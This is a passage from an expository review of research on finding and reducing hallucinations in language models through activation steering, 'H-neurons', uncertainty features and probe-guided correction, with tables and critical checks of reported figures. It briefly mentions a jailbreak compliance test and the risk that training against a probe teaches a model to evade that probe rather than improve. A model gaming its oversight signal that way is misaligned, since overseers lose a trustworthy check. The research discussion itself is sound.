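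Suppose a head's output had only two entries, θ was (−0.6, 0.8) and σ was 0.2. With α at 15, the value the researchers chose, the method adds (−1.8, 2.4), so an output of (0.5, 0.1) becomes (−1.3, 2.5). A shift of 15 standard deviations takes the head's output far outside its usual range, which is one reason to check what else changes.

The main TruthfulQA score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, because the benchmark counts "I have no comment" as true. The table gives percentages before and after steering for Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The multiple-choice column shows how often the model gave the highest probability to a true answer from a supplied list.

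| Model | True × informative | True | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 32.5 → 65.1 | 32.7 → 66.6 | 27.8 → 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 → 74.0 | 55.6 → 88.6 | 33.3 → 38.9 |

Alpaca's score doubled with almost no loss of informativeness. Vicuna's score also rose, but its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84% (the first column divided by the second). When Li and colleagues increased α on LLaMA 7B, the combined score rose and then fell, as the model answered more and more questions with "I have no comment".

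Steering improved multiple-choice scores much less than it improved written answers. If it had mainly made true statements more probable than false ones, both should have risen by similar amounts. A more sceptical style of answering could explain part of the difference, since many correct answers on TruthfulQA reject a popular belief. Putting example questions and answers in the prompt also worked better than steering when each method could use only 5% of the questions. Prompting raised LLaMA 7B's combined score from 30.5% to 49.5%, while steering raised it to 43.5%. Using both raised it to 51.4%.

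Li and colleagues also found that the best direction for detection is not necessarily the best for steering. Moving activations along the probe's weights raised the combined score from 30.5% to 34.8%, while moving them along the difference between averages raised it to 42.3%. A random direction gave 31.2%.

### Finding the H-neurons

Directions involve thousands of numbers at once. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, asked whether a few individual neurons could be responsible for hallucination. They sampled ten responses to each of many TriviaQA questions and kept only the questions that the model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times. They excluded refusals, which left 1,000 questions of each kind. GPT-4o then marked the tokens in each response that contained the answer.

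The next step measures how much each neuron contributes. A neuron j multiplies its activation by its own fixed list of numbers and adds the result, hⱼ, to the output of the layer's feed-forward step, h. Its contribution score, known as CETT, compares the lengths of the two:

CETTⱼ = ‖hⱼ‖ / ‖h‖

If a neuron has an activation of 0.5 and a fixed list of length 1, hⱼ has length 0.5. If the whole output has length 10, the score is 0.5 / 10 = 0.05. Gao and colleagues averaged each neuron's scores over the answer tokens and, separately, over all other tokens.

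They then trained a logistic regression on these averages. Only answer tokens from wrong answers counted as positive examples. Correct answers and all surrounding text counted as negative, so that the classifier would not select neurons that respond to any factual claim or to grammar. To keep the selection small, the researchers added an L1 penalty to the training loss:

penalty = λ Σ |θⱼ|

where θⱼ is the weight on neuron j. This penalty pulls on every weight equally hard, however small the weight has become, so any neuron that doesn't improve the predictions enough ends up with a weight of exactly zero. The H-neurons are those left with positive weights, meaning that a larger contribution predicts a wrong answer. They made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of each model's neurons. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is roughly nine out of 459,000.

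The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent, with the accuracy of a classifier trained on the same number of random neurons in brackets. NQ-Open contains questions people typed into Google, and BioASQ contains biomedical questions. The last column is for questions about things that do not exist, such as who manufactures a medicine with a made-up name.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
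|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

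These are good results for so few neurons. The H-neurons beat random ones in 23 of the 24 comparisons, including on biomedical questions, although the classifier was trained only on trivia. The exception is Llama 3.1 8B on invented entities, where the classifier was right 43.1% of the time and did worse than one using random neurons. Gao and colleagues describe the neurons as detecting fabrication reliably, which is true of the other five models. But those models' high scores on invented entities may be easier to achieve than they look. A model asked about an imaginary medicine should say it doesn't recognise it, so the classifier only has to distinguish answers from refusals. With Mistral 7B, a classifier using random neurons did this correctly 80.9% of the time.

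The same classifiers also worked on the base versions of the models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. That later training changed the H-neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons arise when a model first learns to predict text and persist through later training.

### What happens when researchers scale them

Gao and colleagues tested whether H-neurons affect behaviour by multiplying the neurons' activations by a factor α between 0 and 3 as the model ran. A factor of 0 switches the neurons off, 1 leaves them unchanged, and 3 triples their activations. Because a single neuron contributes little to the layer's total output, its CETT score rises almost in proportion to α.

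The researchers suspected that the neurons encode what they call over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for even when the result is false or unsafe. On this view, a model invents an answer because the user expects one. The researchers chose four tests based on this hypothesis.

| Test | What the prompt contains | What counts as compliance |
|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | A question with a false premise, such as that cats have feathers | Answering without correcting the premise |
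| FaithEval | A passage with invented facts, and a question about it | Choosing the answer that the passage supports |
| Sycophancy | A challenge to the model's correct answer: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | Switching to a wrong answer |
| Jailbreak | A harmful request in wording designed to get past safety training | Giving harmful information |

Compliance generally rose with α on all four tests, by an average of about 3.0 percentage points per unit of α for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. At that rate, switching the neurons off would reduce compliance by two or three points. The rise was not always steady. For example, Gemma 3 4B gave in to pushback more often as α first increased, and then less often. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification pushes the model's activations outside the range it can handle.

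These results support a causal link between the neurons and compliance, but none of the four tests measures how often a model answers ordinary factual questions correctly. The sycophancy test comes closest, since each switch turns a right answer into a wrong one, but it doesn't cover questions the model gets wrong to begin with. FaithEval gives a model a higher score for ignoring its source text, which someone asking a general question may want when the text is wrong. But the same change would make summaries less grounded in the source document, and people who ask for a summary usually want it to be grounded.

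Gao and colleagues chose the penalty λ that gave the highest sum of detection accuracy and TriviaQA performance with the selected neurons switched off. This helps exclude neurons that the model needs for everything it does, but it also means that TriviaQA performance after suppression isn't an independent test. They conclude that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control, because any method also has to keep the model useful.

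### A replication on two Gemma models

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, did measure factual accuracy. They repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, with a slightly different procedure. A simple program checked whether each response contained the correct answer and counted refusals as wrong. The "hallucinated" group could therefore include questions that the model consistently declined to answer, which Gao and colleagues had excluded.

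The detection result replicated, with a classifier using only nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B reaching an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. MedGemma's scores were slightly lower but followed the same order. Cavus and colleagues write that their margins exceed the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but they compare AUROC with accuracy, which does not establish this. The BioASQ result may also be partly due to the dataset's yes-or-no questions, which gave Kossen and colleagues' probes a shortcut.

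Switching the neurons off did not make the answers more accurate. Cavus and colleagues ran 500 questions five times with different random seeds and calculated the share of correct answers at three values of α. They also tested random neurons from the same layers.

| Model and questions | Off (α = 0) | Unchanged (α = 1) | Doubled (α = 2) | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.472 | 0.496 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
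| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.477 | 0.486 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

Suppressing the H-neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 and 0.9 points. Both drops were statistically significant, and Cavus and colleagues interpret them as confirming that the neurons have a causal effect. But the effect is in the wrong direction for making the model more truthful. It is also small, since intervening on random neurons changed accuracy by about as much (1.4 and 1.8 points).

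The drop may reflect more refusals rather than more false statements. The compliance experiments suggest that switching off these neurons makes a model less eager to answer, so some correct answers may have become refusals, which the judging program counts as wrong. Separate counts of wrong answers and refusals would show whether this happened. The researchers also did not check whether suppression damages the model's general abilities, which they call the most important follow-up.

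Correlations between neurons also explain why switching off a handful of them might do so little. Of the 22 neurons selected for Gemma 3 4B across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one neuron that the classifier had not selected. When neurons are this correlated, an L1 penalty tends to make the selection arbitrary. Suppose two neurons always make identical contributions and the classifier needs a total weight of 2. Giving one neuron a weight of 2 and the other 0 incurs the same L1 penalty as giving each a weight of 1, so small chance variations in the data determine which neuron is selected. The more common L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, would be 4 in the first case and 2 in the second, so it spreads the weight across both.

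Two further checks gave similar results. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on resampled data, the average overlap between the chosen sets (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set) was between 0.45 and 0.69. When they switched to an L2 penalty, at most a quarter of the original H-neurons remained among the top-ranked ones. The selected neurons are therefore useful indicators, but many others carry similar information. Switching off nine neurons while leaving those others active may barely affect the associated behaviour.

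Some of the signal carries over between question-answering sets, even when the selected neurons differ. This table gives the AUROC for Gemma 3 4B, with the training set on the left.

| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

Every transfer is above chance by AUROC, although the TriviaQA and BioASQ classifiers shared only four neurons and no neuron appeared in all three sets. The BioASQ classifier could partly rank answers in the other two datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.63 to 0.65. But when it flagged false answers using its original cut-off, its accuracy averaged across the true and false groups was only about 50%, no better than guessing. All three datasets ask for short factual answers. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*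 (2026), which covers a more varied set of six domains, reports much weaker transfer.

### Switching off the signal of not knowing

Other experiments show how suppression can produce the errors it is meant to prevent. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for activity that indicates whether a model recognises a name. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Each direction is called a feature, and many have a meaning that people can identify.

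The researchers questioned Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. For each feature, they calculated the share of known entities on which it was active minus the share of unknown ones. They kept the features for which this difference, or its reverse, stayed large across all four types of entity. One responds to "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another to a made-up player, "Wilson Brown", and a made-up film, "20 Angry Men".

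Ferrando and colleagues then asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost all of them. When the researchers removed that feature's direction from all the weights that could write to it, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the "known" feature also reduced refusals, but only slightly. In one example, the unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, while the steered model made up an answer. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

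The same features affect how the model retrieves facts. Certain attention heads collect facts about an entity and carry them to the end of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made these heads attend less to the entity, even a famous one. Weakening the feature may remove the obstacle to answering, but it can't supply facts the model never learned.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, "can't answer" features are active and lead the model to decline. When the model recognises a name, "known entity" features switch off the "can't answer" features. When the researchers inhibited the "can't answer" features directly, the model invented facts about an unknown person. They suggest that some natural hallucinations happen the same way, when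 a name is familiar enough to switch off the default refusal but the model knows little else about the person.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature that signals doubt in an earlier Gemma chat model. It was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it responds to phrases such as "remains under investigation". A search for signs of falsehood could select this kind of feature by mistake.

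### Steering a model to express its doubt

The opposite approach is to make the model express more doubt when it is uncertain. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, distinguish verbal uncertainty, how much doubt the wording expresses, from the uncertainty that semantic entropy measures. A model that never hedges but gives a different answer each time has low verbal uncertainty and high semantic entropy.

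To find a direction for verbal uncertainty, researchers had a larger model rate how much doubt each answer expressed. They then averaged the hidden states at the end of questions that drew doubtful answers and subtracted the average for questions that drew confident ones. The resulting directions were similar across three datasets. Shifting the model's hidden states along such a direction made its answers more hesitant, and shifting them the other way made its answers more assured.

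Ji and colleagues then used the gap between the two kinds of uncertainty to decide how far to move:

α = semantic uncertainty − verbal uncertainty, with negative values set to 0 and a cap on large ones

If a question has a semantic uncertainty of 0.9 and a verbal uncertainty of 0.2, both on a scale from 0 to 1, α is 0.7 unless the cap is lower. If the verbal uncertainty is higher than the semantic uncertainty, α is 0 and the answer doesn't change.

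The table shows the percentage of responses in each category before and after steering, averaged over TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA. PopQA includes many questions about obscure entities.

| Model | Wrong, unhedged | Wrong, hedged | Correct | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | about 0 → 3.4 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | about 0 → 6.3 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
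| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | about 0 → 8.5 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | about 0 → 3.5 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

Suppressing these activations reduced unhedged errors by between a fifth and two fifths. For Llama 3.1 8B, they fell by 10.1 points. About two thirds of that drop came from the model giving fewer wrong answers, and the rest from hedging answers that were still wrong. The share of questions the model declined rose by 8.8 points, and its share of correct answers fell by 2.1 points. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 60% to 64%. The model did not learn to replace wrong answers with right ones, so the method may be worth using in a medical assistant but not in a quiz game.

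Part of the improvement came from disturbing the model in any direction. When Ji and colleagues replaced their direction with a random one of the same strength, Llama 3.1 8B's unhedged errors on TriviaQA fell from 23.3% to 20.1%, compared with 19.0% for the real direction. The real direction had a clearer advantage on NQ-Open, where it reduced errors from 40.2% to 26.2%, compared with 35.2% for the random one. A version that needs less compute, in which probes predict both kinds of uncertainty from the question without repeated sampling, still reduced errors to 28.5% on NQ-Open but lowered them by only one point on TriviaQA.

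Like semantic entropy, this method tends to miss errors that a model repeats, because α is then zero and the answer stays unhedged. Ji and colleagues call any assertively worded wrong answer a "confident hallucination", whatever probability the model gave it. Their results therefore apply best to guesses that the model words too confidently, and less to confident falsehoods that it also gives high probability.

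### Compliance, refusal, hedging or accuracy

These interventions most clearly change how a model responds when it has no good answer. Scaling H-neurons changes compliance, editing entity-recognition features changes refusal, and steering verbal uncertainty changes both hedging and refusal. There is less evidence that suppression corrects wrong answers.

Some of the evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who applied the directions they had found on TruthfulQA to other tests without adjusting them. These tests used supplied answers, so the model could not improve its score by declining to answer. On TriviaQA, LLaMA 7B gave the true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one 89.6% of the time without steering and 91.1% with it. On questions from Google searches, the figure rose from 46.6% to 51.3%, which is still about chance. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 35.7% to 40.2%. The gains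 are modest, and the model is weak by today's standards, but scores improved on all three tests.

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, provide more direct evidence. They had Qwen2.5 32B write references from memory and looked for neurons that predict errors in each part of a reference, such as the title or the authors. To avoid arbitrary choices among similar neurons, they combined L1 and L2 penalties and kept only the neurons selected in more than 12 of 20 repeats. Switching off the 224 title neurons raised the accuracy of titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, and switching off the 78 author neurons raised the accuracy of author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. Quadrupling the title neurons' activations reduced title accuracy to 4.7%. The required format includes every part of the reference, which leaves the model little room to refuse, so the improvements look like real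 gains in accuracy.

But each figure is based on only about 100 references, so a gain of six points is hard to distinguish from chance. Switching off the venue neurons made venues less accurate (41.2% to 35.1%), and switching off the year neurons made years slightly less accurate. Strengthening the neurons linked to errors in DOIs, the codes that identify papers online, raised the accuracy of author lists to 23.7%, exactly as much as switching off the author neurons had. Switching off random neurons reduced title accuracy to 59.9%. Switching off the targeted neurons did better than switching off random ones for four of the five parts of a reference, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.062). The collapse under amplification is much too large to be noise. It shows that strongly amplifying these neurons can do damage, but a neuron can be necessary for correct answers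 and still cause failures when its activation is four times too high.

The largest test of H-neurons on accuracy found no effect. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* reports results for three models on 200 held-out questions in each of six domains. Switching off the neurons selected for a domain changed the hallucination rate in that domain by 0.2 percentage points, and tripling their activations changed it by less than 0.1. The paper suggests that H-neurons mark hallucinations without controlling them, at least when researchers edit so few, and that the earlier scaling effects may be specific to compliance. On present evidence, developers who want fewer false answers have more reason to steer a model to hedge or decline than to rely on suppression to correct its answers.

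## The case for using a detector to withhold, correct or train

A detector can be useful even if the activations it reads don't cause the error. If the system sends questions with high scores to a search engine, a stronger model or a person, the answer can include facts the model never learned, which steering can't supply.

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach because steering failed in their tests. They trained probes on seven models of 117 million to 7 billion parameters, then shifted the hidden states along each probe's direction by up to three standard deviations either way. This corrected none of the wrong trivia answers. The test was narrow, since they edited one token's hidden state at one layer, whereas Li and colleagues had edited 48 attention heads at every token. Small models also often don't know the answer at all. Still,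 Roy and colleagues reasonably conclude that a system that flags errors needs a way to deal with them other than steering.

Their results support probes less strongly than this conclusion suggests. In the five largest models, the probability of the answer's tokens detected errors better than the probe did, by up to 0.10 AUROC. The probe's remaining advantage is that it can score a question before the model writes anything, but its AUROC at that point was only 0.60 to 0.66 in the four models with more than a billion parameters.

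### Withholding an answer

When to withhold depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs c, and declining is worth 0. If p is the probability that the answer is false, answering is worth (1 − p) − cp on average, so the system should decline when

p > 1 / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should withhold an answer when the detector's estimated probability that it is false exceeds 0.5. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, as it might in a medical assistant, the threshold is 0.1. This rule assumes that the detector's probabilities are calibrated.

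Obeso and colleagues tested withholding on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that these models find very hard. Their LoRA probe scored each token as the model wrote it, and the system stopped and declined to answer as soon as any score exceeded 0.5. They report accuracy on attempted questions and the share attempted, which together give these percentages of all questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
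|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2 → 9.6 | 54.9 → 9.5 | 23.9 → 80.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 5.5 → 2.9 | 24.0 → 4.7 | 70.5 → 92.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.4 → 2.1 | 54.4 → 7.1 | 40.2 → 90.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0 → 1.1 | 8.1 → 1.1 | 89.9 → 97.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.4 → 1.3 | 75.0 → 9.9 | 20.6 → 88.8 |

Wrong answers fell by 80% to 87%, but right answers also fell by 46% to 71%. For the 70B model, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, so about half of its answers were still wrong. Obeso and colleagues call this trade-off impractical for users who expect a system to be both accurate and helpful.

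Withholding should have a smaller downside on easier questions. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on a model's middle-layer hidden states for the question alone. For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, they report that accuracy rose from 85.7% to 91.6% when the system rejected the 20% of questions with the lowest scores, and to 97.7% when it rejected 60%. But their table of labels gives the same model an accuracy of 56.7% on TriviaQA. If that figure applied to the test questions, even a perfect detector could reach only 71% after rejecting a fifth of them (56.7 / 80). The two sets of figures can't describe the same questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

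### Sending doubtful questions elsewhere

When a model declines a question, the user gets no answer, even if another system could have given one. Bhatnagar and colleagues propose a router, a program that chooses which system handles each question. The default model starts writing while the detector scores the question's risk. If the risk is low, the user gets the default model's answer with no delay. If it is high, the router sends the question to a stronger model, a slower reasoning process or a search system. Switching loses less time than it takes to write one token.

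The detector had an AUROC of 0.87 on TriviaQA when it read only the question and 0.94 when it also read the answer. But Bhatnagar and colleagues did not test the router with a stronger model, so they show that it can identify doubtful questions but not how much routing would improve accuracy. They also say that the detector responds to uncertainty and can't catch mistakes in reasoning or errors learned from false training data. The router would therefore let through many of the model's confident errors.

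Other researchers have worked out when a stronger model is worth its price. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) reads the hidden states of a small model, Qwen3 4B, to predict how several other models would perform. For each candidate model, one linear probe estimates the probability p of a correct answer and another the cost c. The router then picks the model with the highest value of

V × p − c

where V is the value of a correct answer. Suppose a small model has a 60% chance of success at a cost of $0.001 and a large one has a 90% chance at $0.01. If a correct answer is worth $0.02, the small model wins by $0.011 to $0.008. If it is worth $0.05, the large one wins by $0.035 to $0.029.

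The savings can be modest. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used a probe on a 7B mathematics model to choose which problems to pass to the larger GPT-OSS 20B. The combined system matched the larger model's 91.2% accuracy at 17% lower cost.

In *HARISSA*, Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a fuller system for organisations that can't send private data to an outside model. They used LoRA to train Qwen 3.5 4B so that its hidden states would better predict whether its answers were correct. The model first answers directly, and a probe at the end of the answer estimates the probability that it is right. If that probability is too low, the system discards the answer and lets the model reason at length. If the new answer also scores too low, a person takes over.

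On MedQA, which consists of multiple-choice medical exam questions, direct answers were 78.8% accurate and took 9.8 seconds. Reasoning every time raised accuracy to 86.2% but took 81.0 seconds. With deferral to a person switched off, the probe-guided system was 85.7% accurate and took only 33.0 seconds, because it used reasoning on just 29% of questions. With deferral on, it passed 8.7% of questions to a person, which removed 32% of the wrong answers. Per 100 questions, it deferred about 4.6 wrong answers and 4.1 right ones, a fairly good use of the person's time. At a 10% deferral rate, the probe left fewer wrong answers than three other confidence measures in five of six comparisons.

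On MedQA, the probe at the end of the question, which scores it before the model answers, had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.83 for the probe at the end of the answer. The best policy for the 4B model was therefore to write every direct answer before deciding. Alkiek and colleagues also trained and tested the probes on questions from the same benchmarks, so the scores might be less reliable on a hospital's own questions.

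### Correcting the flagged claim

Withholding or rerouting a long answer because of one wrong date would waste the rest of it. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) instead try to correct individual claims, and they use probes to train the model to do this better. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, and tested the method on Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model.

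Two probes find the false claims. The localisation probe, a small transformer, divides the answer into claims by predicting whether each token belongs to the same claim as the token before it. The classification probe estimates the probability that a claim is false from the hidden states across the whole claim, at two layers. It reached an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out data. The prompts came from Obeso and colleagues' LongFact++ set. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, labelled the claims in Gemma's answers.

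When the classification probe gives a claim a score of at least 0.7, the system opens a separate prompt. It presents the answer as a student's work, says that a grader has flagged the claim, and asks Gemma to choose one of three actions:

- **Maintain** the claim, if it is confident that the claim is right.
- **Retract** it, if it is unsure and can't supply the right fact.
- **Correct** it, if it knows that the claim is wrong and can replace it.

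Gemma also writes a short passage that carries out the choice. In one example, an answer said that in 2005 the European Commission had blocked Siemens' purchase of Alstom's rail signalling business. The Commission blocked the merger in 2019. Gemma retracted the claim and wrote that it knew of no such decision in 2005 and that the reader should check the source. A successful correction would have had to give the right date.

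Before training, Gemma maintained 39% of the false claims it was given, tried to correct 48% and retracted 13%. Only 15% of the attempted corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions were correct. Flagging a claim is not enough if the model then replaces one error with another.

### Training on the probes' scores

Prasad and colleagues improved the corrections with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Gemini could score each attempted correction or retraction by searching the web, but doing this millions of times would be expensive. The team therefore trained two reward probes, one for corrections and one for retractions, to predict Gemini's grade from hidden states.

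For each flagged claim, Gemma writes 32 responses. The matching probe estimates the probability that each response succeeds, and a copy of the original Gemma checks whether it is readable and specific. Unreadable responses score −0.2 and vague ones score 0. Training favours responses that score above the average of the 32. The probe therefore mainly has to rank responses to the same claim, which is easier than judging every response correctly.

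Because retracting is easier than correcting, a simple reward could teach the model to retract everything. The researchers prevent this by reducing the reward for a retraction:

reward = 0.65 × (s − λ)

Here s is the probe's score and λ is a penalty that changes during training. The formula omits limits that keep s − λ between 0.1 and 0.95. After each step, λ changes by 0.2 × (r − 0.4), where r is the share of responses that are retractions. If 60% are retractions, λ rises by 0.04. When λ is 0.1, a retraction that scores 0.9 earns 0.52, less than a specific correction that scores 0.6.

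Training against a probe can teach a model to evade the probe instead of behaving better. Prasad and colleagues reply that their reward probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes text from the model in training, so that model can't raise its reward by changing its own hidden states. After training, the probes selected responses equally well whether they read the original model or the trained one. The researchers accept that longer training might change this.

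The finished system scans the answer for the first flagged claim and writes 32 possible responses to it. It finds the most common action among them and inserts the highest-scoring response of that kind after the claim. The model then continues from there. The system repeats this until it finds no more flagged claims or reaches a limit on length or the number of insertions.

### Where the 58% reduction comes from

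Prasad and colleagues report that the full system reduced hallucinations by 58% on 999 test prompts. In their detailed results, averaged over three runs, the number of false claims falls at each stage.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | none |
| Trained model, nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model, responses inserted in the text | 9.6 | 45% |
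| After counting resolved claims and damaged true claims | 7.4 | 58% |

The trained model making fewer errors when it writes on its own accounts for 10 points. The largest share, 35 points, comes from having corrections and retractions in the text. A model that has just corrected an error is less likely to build on it, and may also write the rest of the answer more carefully. The remaining 13 points come from resolving the false claims themselves, minus the true claims the system wrongly changed.

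Much of this improvement does not require training. With the same monitoring and inserted responses, the original Gemma had about 31% fewer hallucinations. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's own summary of the work, attributes 24.9 points of that reduction to the effect of inserted text on later claims. The researchers also trained Gemma to imitate the graded examples, without reinforcement learning. With monitoring, this version had 39% fewer hallucinations in a single run. Reinforcement learning therefore adds a good deal, but a developer who used the trained model without the detector would get only the 10% reduction.

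In the full system, the classification probe had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56, so it missed 44% of the false claims. Of the false claims the probe caught, the model fixed 22% and correctly retracted 36%, leaving 42% unresolved. A retraction counts as a success although the reader still doesn't learn the right fact. Some "fixed" claims are also less informative than the term implies. For example, the model replaced an invented 2010 cancer study with a general statement about the field, and Gemini graded this as a fix.

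The reduction did not come simply from saying less. Without insertions, the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 originally. With insertions, it made 59.1, but the number of claims not labelled false rose from about 46 to 50. Some of these may be in the inserted text. Gemini chose the trained model's answers, without insertions, in 50.9% of comparisons, effectively a tie. Across ten standard benchmarks, the MMLU score changed most, falling from 69.2% to 67.2%, and the others moved by a point or less.

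Inserted responses can also disrupt an answer. In one example, the model was explaining a real US Supreme Court decision, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, when it wrongly retracted its claim to know of the case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had said. Prasad and colleagues found this kind of failure in about 3% of answers.

### Cost and the problem of a single grader

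The reward probes used about $3,818 of computing time over the first 300 training steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost at least $344,064, based on 32,768 responses per step and $35 per thousand web searches. That 90-fold saving excludes the cost of labelling the probes' training data. To produce those labels, Gemini checked nearly 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 responses. At the same price and one search per request, this would add roughly $58,000 and reduce the saving on a single run to about sixfold. A developer could reuse the labels in later runs, which would increase the average saving per run.

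The bigger weakness is that Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the training data and evaluated the result, using the same instructions. If Gemini tends to reject true but obscure facts, the probes will learn to flag them, the model will learn to retract them, and the evaluation will count the retractions as improvements. Prasad and colleagues manually checked more than 500 examples, but they don't report how often they disagreed with Gemini. The test prompts also came from the same collection as the training prompts, and all the results are for one 12B model. The 58% would be much more convincing if a different grader found a similar figure on prompts from another collection.

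The choice of reward seems to matter. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers used Gemma's own written grades as the reward, and the model hallucinated more after training. In a later test without training, they had the original Gemma write 256 responses to each flagged claim. Selecting responses with the probes resolved nearly 15 percentage points more of the claims than selecting with Gemma's written grades.

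### When false claims are rare

On test prompts that asked for dense factual detail, 28% of the original model's claims were false, compared with 16% with insertions. Many everyday uses would produce fewer errors, which would change how useful each flag is.

Suppose a document contains 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. A detector with a recall of 0.56 catches 56 of them. If its precision is 0.85, it raises about 66 flags, so it wrongly flags about 10 of the 900 true claims, a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. If only 20 of the 1,000 claims were false, and the recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, the detector would catch about 11 false claims and wrongly flag about 11 true ones, so about half its flags would be wrong.

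Even this is somewhat optimistic, because it assumes that precision stays at 0.85 when 10% of claims are false. Prasad and colleagues measured that precision on text with more errors, where the system wrongly flagged an average of about 0.9 claims per answer, or 1.8% of the roughly 50 other claims in each. The table compares the two false-alarm rates for 1,000 claims.

| False claims | False-alarm rate | False claims caught | True claims flagged | Flags that are correct |
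|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1% | 56 | 10 | 85% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 11 | 11 | 51% |
| 100 | 1.8% | 56 | 16 | 77% |
| 20 | 1.8% | 11 | 18 | 39% |

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds to it. Sending a true claim to a search engine wastes a little time and money, but changing the text can introduce an error. The original Gemma maintained between 29% and 44% of the true claims that the detector wrongly flagged, while the trained model maintained almost none. This was predictable because training gave no reward for maintaining a claim. The detector's threshold is therefore the only real protection for true claims.

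If 2% of claims were false, the trained model would, at the 58% success rate above, resolve about 6 of the 11 false claims it caught. It would also change about 11 true claims. If we ignore the effect on later text, the corrections would do more harm than good when fewer than about 3% of claims were false, or 5% at the higher false-alarm rate.

A developer can reduce this harm by adjusting the scores to the new base rate. If true claims and false claims each still produce the same kinds of hidden states as before, the adjustment is to multiply the odds of falsehood by the new base-rate odds and divide by the old ones. About 23% of the claims in the probe's training data were false, which gives odds of 0.30. A base rate of 2% gives odds of 0.02. The adjustment therefore lowers a score of 0.7, or odds of 2.33, to odds of about 0.16, or a probability of 14%. A system that changes text only when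 a claim is probably false should leave that claim alone, although a search might still be worthwhile.

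## The case that detectors read familiarity or uncertainty rather than falsehood

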